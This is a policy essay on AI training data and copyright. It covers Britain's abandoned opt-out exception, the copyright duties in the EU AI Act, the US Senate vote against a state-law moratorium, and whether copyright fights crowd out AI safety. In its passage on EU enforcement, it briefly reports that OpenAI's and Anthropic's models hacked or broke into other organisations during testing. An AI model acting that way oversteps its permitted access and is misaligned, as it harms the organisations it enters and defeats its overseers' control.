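Polls show that Britons lean towards creators, but there is little evidence that many would change their vote over training data, so ministers could have ignored this preference. In December 2024 the government proposed letting AI companies train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out. Musicians, authors and newspapers then turned the public's mild preference into a serious political problem, and by March 2026 the government had abandoned the proposal.

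### Concentrated and diffuse stakes

The American political scientist James Q. Wilson offered an explanation for why small groups so often beat large ones. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether people expect the costs to fall on a few or on everyone, and did the same for the benefits. People organise when they have a lot at stake, but barely notice a policy that affects them only slightly.

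If a few people benefit and everyone pays a little, as with a subsidy to one industry, the few lobby and nobody else notices. Wilson called this client politics. In what he called entrepreneurial politics, everyone benefits a little and a few firms pay. The firms resist, and the policy usually fails unless somebody makes a cause of it, as Ralph Nader did for car safety in the 1960s. In interest-group politics, two small groups with a lot at stake fight each other. Majority opinion matters most in majoritarian politics, where everyone pays and everyone benefits, as with state pensions.

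Ministers saw the copyright exception as a gain for the whole economy. The UK government's impact assessment, *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), cites an estimate that AI adoption could add £55 billion to £140 billion to British output in 2030. Nobody knows how much of that depends on copyright law. If 1% of it did, the gain would be about £10 to £25 a year for each adult. An illustrator who lost three commissions to an image generator would lose far more than that and would notice the loss.

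AI companies also had a lot at stake, but a British copyright exception would have legalised training in Britain, and OpenAI and Google already trained their models mostly elsewhere. The government knew of no training of the most advanced models in British data centres. Creators, by contrast, believed they were defending their incomes.

Wilson's scheme is better at predicting who will organise than who will win. Mild majority support in the polls probably helped the creators in this case, mainly because ministers lacked public backing and could expect little credit from voters for resisting campaigners such as Paul McCartney.

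### The case for an exception

The consultation offered four choices: leave the law alone, require licences in all cases, allow data mining for any purpose, or allow it with an opt-out. Ministers preferred the opt-out, which was similar to the one in European law. They hoped it would give owners enough control over their works and developers easy enough access to them.

The best argument for a copyright exception is that refusing one protects creators less than it seems to, because copyright applies where the copying happens. The Startup Coalition, which represents young technology companies, told the government that developers would train on British works regardless of British law, and that Britain would miss the economic benefit. A large American company can train in Virginia, but a small British company that fine-tunes an existing model (trains it further on specialised material) often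 cannot move the work abroad.

Researchers had a similar complaint. The BioIndustry Association argued that a firm with lawful access to scientific papers should be able to analyse them by machine as freely as a person can read them. Three quarters of its members are small or medium-sized businesses. Few novelists would lose sales if drug companies searched journal articles for patterns. Anthropic, which wanted an exception without an opt-out, also argued that the exception would improve AI safety.

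Ministers never showed that their proposal would achieve much. They conceded that an exception "may not be decisive" when a company chooses where to train, because chips, energy prices and business support matter too. The effect also depended on how many owners opted out. Creators predicted that few would manage it, since copies of a song or picture turn up on sites the owner doesn't control. Several AI developers predicted that so many owners would opt out that the exception would be nearly useless. Both sides therefore had reason to object, and very few defended the proposal. Google supported a modified version. OpenAI and Anthropic preferred an exception without an opt-out, and techUK, the technology industry's trade body, reported that some of its members saw the proposal as the minimum Britain needed to stay competitive.

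### The campaign

The Society of Authors, UK Music and the newspaper publishers already had staff, members and contacts in Parliament, so creators did not have to build a new organisation. On 25 February 2025, the day the consultation closed, national newspapers carried the same front-page slogan, "Make It Fair". That day more than 1,000 musicians, among them Kate Bush, also released an album of recordings of empty studios. Its track titles, read in order, formed a message that the government must not legalise music theft. In May hundreds of artists, including Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed a letter to the prime minister.

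The law firm Squire Patton Boggs called the campaign "well-coordinated" in *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026). The campaign also had an advantage few lobbies have, because newspapers own copyright and could argue their case on their own front pages. Start-ups that wanted a copyright exception had no comparable outlet.

Famous creators got the attention, but less famous ones gave MPs a reason to think the problem was widespread. Caroline Dinenage, the Conservative MP who chairs the House of Commons committee on culture and media, told the authors' collecting society ALCS that she found the range of creators' concerns striking (*If authors can't make a living, we will all be poorer*, 2026).

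### The fight over the data bill

While the consultation was open, creators also pushed for legislation. Beeban Kidron, a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent, wanted a law that would force AI companies to disclose whose work they had used. The government had delayed its promised AI bill, so she tried to amend the Data (Use and Access) Bill, which was mostly about subjects such as digital identity and the sharing of customer data. That bill suited her because it started in the Lords, where the government has no majority.

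Peers added her transparency rules in January 2025, and MPs removed them in March. Both houses must agree on the same text before a bill becomes law, so the bill then went back and forth between them. MPs rejected a new version of the rules by 287 to 88, and peers voted 272 to 125 to restore it, according to Decision Marketing's *Data reforms hit as Lords mount revolt over AI copyright*. A week later peers backed a revised amendment by 287 to 118. The minister arguing against the amendment warned that "jumping the gun on one issue" would make it harder to settle the others, the BBC reported in *Peers demand more protection from AI for creatives*.

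The government also had a procedural advantage. The Commons has claimed control over public money since 1678, and it can reject a Lords amendment simply because it would cost money. MPs therefore did not have to address copyright when they rejected Kidron's amendment on 22 May. The House of Lords' *Commons Disagreement with Lords Amendment with a Reason* (2025) records their only stated reason, that the amendment "would involve charges on public funds".

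Kidron asked for less in each new version of her amendment. The version MPs rejected on 22 May would have required ministers to lay draft regulations before Parliament within six months of a report on AI and copyright. The next version would have required only a ministerial statement on the scale of infringement and a draft bill. Peers passed it by 242 to 116, but MPs rejected it by 317 to 185 on 3 June, according to the Labour MP Vaz (2025).

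Government support in the Lords shrank from 125 votes to 118 to 116. Michael Dobbs, a Conservative peer who wrote the novel *House of Cards*, compared it to Napoleon's retreat from Moscow, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025). Ministers could withstand these defeats because they had a large majority in the Commons and the bill contained things peers wanted. Parallel Parliament's *Commons Reason* (2025) records a minister's warning on 4 June that insisting again could cause the whole bill to fail, including help for bereaved parents and new offences covering intimate deepfakes. Peers defeated the government again that day. On 11 June, after nine and a half hours of debate in the last four rounds alone, they let the bill through.

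In return, creators got a legal requirement for ministers to publish two reports. Section 135 of the Act required an assessment of the economic effect of each option in the consultation on copyright owners and AI developers. Section 136 required a report with proposals on technical standards, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement, and it had to consider models developed abroad. Ministers had nine months to publish both, and six months to publish a progress statement. Nothing in these sections obliged them to change the law. If Kidron's penultimate demand had survived, ministers would have had to give MPs a statement on the scale of infringement by mid-June 2026.

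### Consultations as evidence of opinion

The UK government published two counts of the consultation responses. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025), dated 15 December, covers only the 10,112 people and organisations who used the online form. Its *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in March, adds about 1,400 emails, for a total of 11,520.

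| Preferred option | Online only | Online and email |
|---|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| No change to the law | 7% | 10% |
| Exception with opt-out (the government's proposal) | 3% | 3% |
| Exception without opt-out | 0.5% | "very low" |

Counting those who backed either compulsory licensing or the existing law, 91% of respondents wanted no new exception, so the fall from 88% to 81% does not mean creators lost support. If both columns count everyone who responded, roughly three in ten emails backed compulsory licensing and about as many backed the existing law. Britain's existing law already requires a licence for most commercial training, and many people who chose compulsory licensing mainly wanted better enforcement.

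The 91% is a share of the people who responded, not of the public, a distinction TechRadar's report missed. About one in 4,800 British adults took part. The creative industries support more than two million British jobs, 7% of the total, so one in 200 of those workers could have supplied every response.

Self-selection can greatly distort a consultation's result. The ratio of the two sides among respondents equals their ratio in the population multiplied by how much more likely one side is to respond. Online, supporters of compulsory licensing outnumbered supporters of the government's plan by about 29 to 1. An evenly divided public would produce that result if supporters of licensing were 29 times as likely to respond. In the YouGov poll for Diffusion, people sided with creators by about 4 to 1. If that is close to the truth, the creators' side was about seven times as likely to respond,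 so the consultation identified the majority correctly but greatly exaggerated its margin.

Template letters were a smaller problem. More than 3,000 responses copied or adapted text campaign groups had circulated, but even if all of them were online votes for licensing, removing them would leave 83% in favour. Sending a template letter takes less effort than writing from scratch, but the sender may hold the view just as sincerely.

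The government cautioned in December that the split "partly reflects" the large response from creators, and noted that most technology companies who replied wanted an exception of some kind. In March it added that the researchers and cultural organisations who responded may not represent everyone who uses AI. Wilson's theory would predict that some users would be missing, because someone who might start a company in 2028 with the help of an exception has no trade body and doesn't know about the consultation.

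The impact assessment cites a musicians' organisation's survey in which 99% of creators said companies had scraped their work without consent. It also cites an artists' collecting society's survey in which 22% had identified such use and 63% were unsure. Developers rarely disclose what they trained on, so the 99% probably reflects suspicion more than knowledge.

Consultations are still useful for finding problems that officials have missed, and one good response is enough to do that. Some respondents asked what would happen if one co-writer of a song opted out and the others did not. About 80 officials read the responses themselves, after the government had promised not to use AI to do it. Politicians can also learn from the number of responses how many people will go to some trouble over an issue, which a poll can't show.

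Japan's experience suggests that the number of responses alone doesn't decide the outcome. In early 2024 its Agency for Cultural Affairs invited comments on draft guidance about AI and copyright and received about 25,000, more than twice the British total, many of them from worried creators. The final guidance limited Japan's existing exception for data analysis, excluding, for example, datasets sold specifically for analysis and material behind technical barriers to copying, but the exception itself stayed. To remove it, Japanese creators would have had to get the law changed, while British creators only had to stop a change their government wanted to make.

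### What creators won

The government published its report on 18 March 2026, the day it was due. It said an exception with an opt-out was "no longer the government's preferred way forward" because of strong opposition, gaps in the evidence, and court cases abroad that could change the situation. The accompanying assessment put no monetary value on any option. In a written statement to MPs that day, UK Parliament's *Copyright and AI Progress* (2026), ministers said they no longer had a preferred option.

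They also declined to do what creators had asked for. On transparency, they promised to develop best practice with the industry and keep watching foreign rules. They decided against intervening in the licensing market. And they refused to apply British copyright law to models trained abroad, because companies might delay releasing those models in Britain or withdraw from the market. This refusal probably hurt creators the most, since training abroad remains the main way to avoid British law.

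The campaign defeated the exception but won creators no new rights. It failed to get a transparency law even though it had the same celebrities and public sympathy behind it. The most likely explanation is that existing law favoured the creators. They only had to make the exception look more trouble than it was worth to stop it, but a transparency law required them to outvote a government with a large majority.

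Creators were not solely responsible for even the half of their campaign that succeeded. Some of the most important AI companies didn't want the opt-out version, and ministers had little evidence that it would bring AI training to Britain. A proposal that the industry strongly supported might have survived the same campaign.

Blocking it still has some value, because publishers can't sell what developers may legally take for free. The Independent Publishers' Guild reported that 39% of its members had licensed material to AI companies or were in active talks to do so. But the Creators' Rights Alliance said that few deals had benefited individual creators, and that any payments to them would be very small.

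The victory may not be permanent either. A House of Lords committee urged ministers to explicitly rule out a broad exception. Ministers did not do so in their May reply, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted in *UK government responds to House of Lords report on copyright and AI*. The March report also discusses a narrower exception for science and research. This exception could exclude models that generate competing books or music, and it would address the industry's strongest argument. Creators would find it harder to mobilise against, because far fewer of them would lose anything.

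### Since the March report

Ministers promised a consultation in the summer of 2026 on digital replicas, AI imitations of a person's face or voice. They also promised a taskforce on labelling AI-made content, a working group for independent creators, and a review of creators' tools for controlling their work online. In July, Kanishka Narayan became the first AI minister to sit in the Cabinet. World IP Review's headline, *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*, gives an idea of how rights holders reacted.

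In August the government answered Phelan's petition *Protect creators' rights*, which called for a legal duty to disclose training data. The government was still considering the idea and did not commit to legislating. While the petition was open, it had 10,463 signatures, which is close to the number of consultation responses and about a tenth of what is needed for Parliament to consider a debate. Some people presumably did both, and judging by the two counts, the active part of the campaign seems to be in the low tens of thousands.

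The consultation on digital replicas had not begun by 13 October, when Dinenage wrote to the minister for creative industries to ask when it would, and which minister was responsible for AI and copyright after departments were reorganised. Her letter, the House of Commons' *AI and copyright* (2026), asked for an answer by 30 October. Creators may get a change in the law sooner from the courts. In November, Getty Images asked the Court of Appeal to overturn the ruling that Stability AI's model was not an infringing copy, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A win for Getty could make it riskier to offer some foreign-trained models in Britain, a step ministers had chosen not to take through legislation.

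## Copyright demands inside AI laws in Europe and the United States

Beeban Kidron tried to add a disclosure rule on AI training to a British bill about other subjects, but MPs removed it. The European Union passed a similar rule as part of its AI Act, a 2024 law mostly about harmful and risky uses of AI. The US Congress has passed no law on training data, but American creators were part of a coalition that stopped it from suspending state AI laws in July 2025.

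### The copyright clauses in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's original proposal, from April 2021, had no copyright duties. It dealt with uses of AI such as hiring software and had almost nothing on general-purpose models. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while the European Parliament was still working on its version. In June 2023 the Parliament voted to make developers of generative models publish a summary of the copyrighted material they trained on. In the deal they reached that December, the Parliament and the member states widened the summary to all training content, added a duty to respect opt-outs, and created safety duties for the most powerful models.

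Creators needed only a clause in a law that most politicians already wanted, rather than a majority for a separate copyright law. The safety duties don't seem to have depended on creators' support. In the last weeks of negotiation, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for general-purpose models because they worried about European competitiveness, not copyright.

Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU. The company must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to find and respect opt-outs from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content used to train the model. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements, but not from these two duties. Neither duty gives authors a right to payment, and the copyright policy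 does little for those who have not opted out.

The summary is more useful to large publishers than to individuals. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) explains that developers should describe their datasets, name their crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), and list the top 10% of the domains they scraped. Small companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A national newspaper will probably find its domain listed but can't tell which articles the developer used, and an illustrator's small portfolio site probably won't be listed at all. The Commission recommends that developers answer owners who ask about a particular domain, but this is voluntary. In a joint letter published by the European Magazine Media Association, rights holders had complained that an early draft of the summary template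 would not let them work out whether a developer had used their content.

The Act also tries to cover training abroad, which British ministers declined to do. Recital 106 extends the copyright duty to any provider selling in the EU, wherever the training happened (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). A company that trained its model in Virginia has grounds to contest this, because a recital only explains a law's purpose and copyright law normally doesn't apply abroad. Even so, the Commission can demand a copyright policy from anyone who wants to sell a model in Europe.

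Article 55 adds duties for developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must test the models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and guard against theft. The risks include chemical and biological weapons, loss of control and cyberattacks, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Article 55 doesn't mention copyright. OpenAI has both copyright and safety duties, while a small company with an image generator can have copyright duties without safety duties.

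### Who signed which chapter

In July 2025 the Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they comply. Independent experts wrote its three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters correspond to Article 53, and the safety and security chapter corresponds to Article 55. Companies that accept the copyright chapter promise, among other things, that their crawlers will obey robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner wants crawlers to avoid.

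The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies as signatories and adds that Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, are not on the list.

| Company | Transparency | Copyright | Safety and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral | signed | signed | signed |
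| xAI | refused | refused | signed |
| Meta | refused | refused | refused |

xAI said that it supported AI safety but that the copyright provisions were "an over-reach", according to Legal60's *Elon Musk's xAI to sign European Union's safety and security code*. This is the clearest case of copyright demands costing an AI law some of a developer's cooperation. The cost was small, because the chapters were separate and xAI could refuse one and still sign another. A single document might have lost xAI's signature altogether. Meta's refusal is weaker evidence, since it objected to the whole code as too restrictive, as TechInformed reported. Both companies still have to obey the Act and must show their compliance in some other way.

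Rights holders also criticized the code, complaining in March 2025 that the third draft no longer required companies to be open about how they handle requests to keep content out of scraping (Fortune, 2025). The Commission gave them the same answer it had given earlier that week to critics who thought the draft too weak on systemic risks. The two groups apparently did not work together.

### Enforcement in Europe

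Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for supervising AI models, could only deal with developers informally. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes how the Office can now demand documents, then examine a model, and finally order changes or a withdrawal from the market. The Commission can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €100 billion in turnover, the limit is €3 billion, more than Anthropic paid to settle the authors' suit over pirated books.

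The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked extra questions of developers whose models pose systemic risk (Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests about safety, security and how they train their models, according to MLex.

Safety incidents probably made the requests more urgent. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, and Anthropic then said that its models had broken into three other organisations during testing. Fortune (2026) reported these incidents and that the AI Office was adding 38 staff. The office would have gained its powers in August anyway, but if safety scares bring it more staff and attention, it may also enforce the copyright duties more effectively.

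The Commission doesn't seem to have fined anyone under Article 53 yet. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported doubts about whether leading developers' disclosures were detailed enough. Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply, so creators may wait another year for training-data summaries for the models that first angered them.

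The courts could matter more than the AI Office. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026), delivered on 3 November, advises the EU's Court of Justice on a Hungarian publisher's case against Google. Maciej Szpunar considered the questions about training inadmissible because nothing suggested that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. He analysed them anyway and concluded that training involves copying but the exception for text and data mining covers it. The judges don't have to follow him, and they may not rule on training at all if they agree that the questions are hypothetical. If they accepted his whole analysis, the opt-out would remain the main protection for European owners, and the AI Act's duty to respect it would matter more.

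The Parliament already considers the present rules inadequate, and in March 2026 it called for fair payment and stronger transparency. The Commission replied that it was reviewing the 2019 copyright directive, studying a central register of opt-outs, and considering measures to help copyright owners sell licences. The AI Act's negotiators had left the question of payment to copyright law, and the review would bring it back there.

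### The vote of 99 to 1

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing laws regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's version would instead have required states to refrain from regulating AI if they wanted a share of a new $500 million fund. On 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with only Thom Tillis, a Republican from North Carolina, voting to keep it.

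The moratorium came closer to surviving than the lopsided margin suggests. Ted Cruz, its main sponsor in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost. Two days earlier, he had agreed on a compromise with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, that shortened the moratorium to five years and exempted state laws on child safety and on the use of people's names, voices and likenesses. Republicans held 53 of the 100 seats. If all 47 senators on the Democratic side opposed the moratorium, they needed four Republicans to join them, because the vice president could have broken a 50–50 tie in its favour. Josh Hawley had already said he would oppose it, and Blackburn could plausibly have been one of the other deciding votes.

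She abandoned the compromise on 30 June, saying it could let Big Tech "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives". She added that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed federal ones such as the Kids Online Safety Act and an online privacy framework.

Blackburn had good reason to care about creators, since Tennessee's music industry is a large employer. In 2024 the state had passed the ELVIS Act, which protects people's voices from AI imitation, and a moratorium might have stopped the state from enforcing it. That risk probably explains why the compromise exempted laws on likeness, but not why Blackburn abandoned the compromise, since the exemption was still there. Critics had pointed out that the exempted laws would lose their protection if they put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. That wording threatened child-safety laws as much as the ELVIS Act,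 and the federal laws Blackburn wanted passed first were about children and privacy. Her statement did not ask for a copyright law, although she was already co-sponsoring a Senate bill that covered training.

Other opponents mostly argued that the moratorium would intrude on the powers of the states. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it, as had 17 Republican governors, who would not normally oppose a president of their own party. Concern for creators was probably a supporting reason, which made one pivotal senator harder to satisfy. Child safety did more to turn her against the moratorium, and the states' objections made it easy for the rest of her party to follow her.

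The ELVIS Act, which she was defending, covers what a model produces, not consent for training. A model can imitate a singer even if its developer licensed every recording. States can do little about training itself. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's background paper *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025) notes that the federal Copyright Act reserves to Congress any right equivalent to copyright. A state can make developers disclose their training data, but it probably can't give authors a right to be paid for it.

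### What the vote preserved

Three months later California passed SB 53, its safety law for the largest developers. Under the House version the state could not have enforced it until 2035. Under the Senate version California could probably have kept the law by giving up its share of the fund, although opponents feared that older broadband grants were also at risk. Giving up the money would have been harder for a poorer state. In December 2025 New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar safety law.

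The vote against the moratorium therefore protected laws about severe risks, even though the debate was mostly about children and states' rights. Some safety groups campaigned against the moratorium, but the senators who mattered most focused on other issues. Complaints about training data contributed only a little to the outcome.

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted or personal information. xAI sued to block the law days before it took effect, arguing that it would force the company to reveal trade secrets. xAI took much the same position in Europe, where it accepted safety commitments but rejected commitments on training data.

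### New attempts to override state laws

Republican leaders tried again in late 2025, through the annual defence bill, and failed. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and his advisers to draft a federal law to override them. The order told the advisers to leave state child-safety laws alone but made no such exception for laws protecting creators, though Blackburn had spoken up for both groups.

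The White House published its recommendations to Congress in March 2026. *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) quotes the administration's belief that training on copyrighted material "does not violate copyright laws". The White House asked Congress not to influence the courts' decision on fair use. It suggested that Congress protect people's voices and likenesses and let copyright owners negotiate fees collectively without breaking antitrust law. The administration therefore supported helping creators with imitation, the complaint that had mattered in 2025, but opposed a law on training.

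In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page draft would freeze state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of the leading developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Unions and consumer groups objected, and in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. AB 2013 concerns how developers build their models, so the freeze could suspend it unless the final text makes an exception.

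A Senate version goes further on safety. In September, John Thune, Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a bill that would make developers design their most advanced models to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe, and override state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, drawing on Reuters' reporting). The senators had not published a text, so it wasn't clear whether the bill would deal with training data.

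Unlike in 2025, supporters of preempting state AI laws now offer federal safety rules in exchange. This could satisfy some of the senators who care about severe risk, and an exemption for child-safety laws could satisfy others. Neither would meet creators' demands on AI training. Creators' opposition to preemption helped save state safety rules in 2025, but opposing such a bill would now mean opposing federal safety rules.

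As early as March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House in its proposals for both a federal law overriding state AI laws and continued access to training material, TechSpot reported.

### The national-security argument in court

On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, as the government may do in any suit that affects the interests of the United States. The Intercept's *Intercept Copyright Lawsuit* (2026) reproduces the filing. The department argues that the armed forces and intelligence agencies need advanced AI for work such as analysing intelligence and recommending targets, and that adversaries want the same abilities. It concludes that a rule that training infringes copyright would threaten national security by making it much harder to build a strong American AI industry.

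The department also argues, on competition grounds, that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford licences and that most of the fees would go to established media groups with huge archives. Creators' groups can partly answer this, because small developers could pay less under a collective licence. The department takes no position on whether a licensing system would be workable, but says one would at least slow innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage.

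The department doesn't show that AI's military value depends on free access to books and newspapers. A developer that pays for training data can still use it, so the harm to national security depends on the price, which the department doesn't estimate. In *Does Copyright Law Lose to National Security?*, Alan Shimel (2026) objects that competition with China is not among the four factors of fair use. If the country needs his property to win the race, he writes, the country can pay for it. Shimel runs a publishing company and says he is not a neutral observer, but he is right about the statute. The filing does not bind the judge, though the department's separate legal claims, that training is highly transformative and that market dilution is a flawed theory, are more likely to influence him than the national security argument.

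Companies could use the national-security argument against safety legislation as easily as against copyright. Mandatory tests before release also slow model development, and a company could say they help foreign adversaries. But safety advocates can appeal to national security too, since a stolen model or one that helps someone build a weapon is a security problem, while creators have no comparable reply. The filing itself quotes a June 2026 executive order that calls for the "most secure technology" as well as the best.

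European lawmakers shared the US government's worry about competition but drew the opposite conclusion. Constantin (2026), in *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight*, contrasts the Justice Department's filing with recital 106 of the EU's AI Act, which is meant to stop developers from gaining an advantage in Europe by training under weaker copyright rules elsewhere. The US government fears that American companies will lose to rivals that don't pay for training data, while European lawmakers fear that companies that respect opt-outs will lose to those that don't.

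The US government has not always taken a single position on AI and copyright. In May 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that fair use depended on the case, and that using vast collections of copyrighted work to make competing commercial content could go beyond it. The next day, the administration told the office's head, Shira Perlmutter, that she was dismissed. Shimel notes that the motive is disputed, and courts have kept Perlmutter in place while she contests the dismissal.

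### Bills that have not become law

Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have come closest to joining the grievance over training data to AI safety, but in separate bills. Their AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, of July 2025, would create an opt-in rule by letting people sue a company that trained on their copyrighted works or personal data without express prior consent. A successful plaintiff could recover at least $1,000. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, of September 2025, would require developers of the most advanced models to submit them to a testing programme at the Department of Energy, with fines of at least $1 million a day for deploying a model without taking part. Neither bill has passed. The senators' reasons for separating them aren't public, but the bills have different opponents because the consent bill threatens the business of almost any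 company that trains a model, while the risk bill affects only a few.

The TRAIN Act would require less of developers. It would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer used a particular work subpoena the training records. Its Senate sponsors include the Republicans Blackburn and Hawley and two Democrats, and two House members introduced a companion bill in January 2026. The CLEAR Act would instead require developers to file notices of the copyrighted works they used, for a public database. Disclosure bills are easier to support than consent bills because a senator can vote for one without deciding whether training is fair use.

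Blackburn has also drafted a much larger bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would make companies liable for training on copyrighted material. This provision contradicts President Trump's position. In April 2025, before the moratorium vote, she and two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Martin Heinrich, had already reintroduced the COPIED Act, which Giella lists among the bills that would impose liability for training on at least some copyrighted material.

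The table shows the status of the main measures on training data in early December 2026.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Copyright policy and public summary of training content | In force, with enforcement since August 2026 |
| California AB 2013 | Public summary of training data | In force since January 2026 |
| TRAIN Act | Subpoena for training records | Introduced in both houses of Congress |
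| CLEAR Act | Notices to the Copyright Office and a public database | Introduced in the Senate |
| AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act | Right to sue over training without consent | Introduced in the Senate |
| COPIED Act | Liability for training on at least some copyrighted works | Introduced in the Senate |
| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Liability for training on copyrighted works | Discussion draft |

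Both measures in force require disclosure but not payment. All the federal bills will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again.

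## Whether copyright disputes crowd out AI safety

The EU put copyright and safety duties into one law, while American senators have kept them in separate bills. In both places the two subjects need the attention of the same few politicians. Disputes over training data could crowd out AI safety by using up the public's capacity for worry, the space that news editors give to AI, or the time that ministers and parliaments have for new laws.

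The opposite complaint, that talk of human extinction distracts from present harms, is much older. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks it into steps that are just as useful here. Anyone who alleges distraction has to show that the effect happened, that the talk caused it, and that the other concern lost something as a result. For example, investment in AI rose while people were talking about extinction, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment, and the investment then made people more worried. Similarly, a safety bill that stalls during a copyright dispute may have stalled for another reason.

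### The finite pool of worry

Some psychologists think that people have a finite pool of worry, so worry about a new threat reduces worry about old ones. Researchers have tested this mainly on climate change, because the COVID-19 pandemic suddenly gave people another major threat to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020 for *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (2021). They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents saw it as a bigger threat than the virus.

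*Climate Anxiety in Perspective*, a review of research on young people's mental health, cites other studies in which worry about climate change fell during the pandemic and during armed conflicts. It also cites falls in online discussion of the climate and in attention to climate news, and calls the evidence for the finite pool mixed. The findings on attention are easy to reconcile with the British survey, since people can stop reading about a threat without thinking it has shrunk.

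Concern about climate change may be unusually hard to displace, because the British public had heard about it for decades. Opinion on AI is newer and sometimes moves fast, as it did on data centres. But copyright is unlikely to displace other worries. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a study of wartime Ukraine, contrasts climate change with war, which is a direct, intense and personal threat. The use of training data is not that kind of threat to most voters, though an AI agent that breaks into a government system comes closer.

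When Talbot Mills Research asked Australians an open question about AI's biggest risk, only 1% named creativity and intellectual property, so copyright could have drawn at most one percentage point away from loss of control. When the firm gave respondents a list, 72% were concerned about copyright and 68% about AI surpassing human control, so at least 40% were concerned about both.

### Experiments on extinction stories

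The best experimental evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and balanced the samples for ideology and gender.

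The researchers divided participants into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group about AI as a possible catastrophe, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. The fourth, the control group, read nothing. To keep the style the same across groups, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

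The table shows how reading about catastrophe changed the ratings. The adjusted *p* is the probability of a result at least that large arising by chance, corrected for the number of comparisons. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the correction three or four of them would pass the usual 5% test even if the headlines had no effect.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted *p* |
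|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
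| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Extinction headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe. Only one of the seven changes in ratings of immediate harm was negative, a fall of 0.42 points in May. There was no such fall in the larger June experiment. The *p*-value that Hoes and Gilardi report implies that the June result is consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so a true effect as large as the one in May is unlikely. The experiments differed, though. In May, each participant rated one randomly chosen statement about each kind of outcome, and half the sample was British. In June, American participants rated all the statements.

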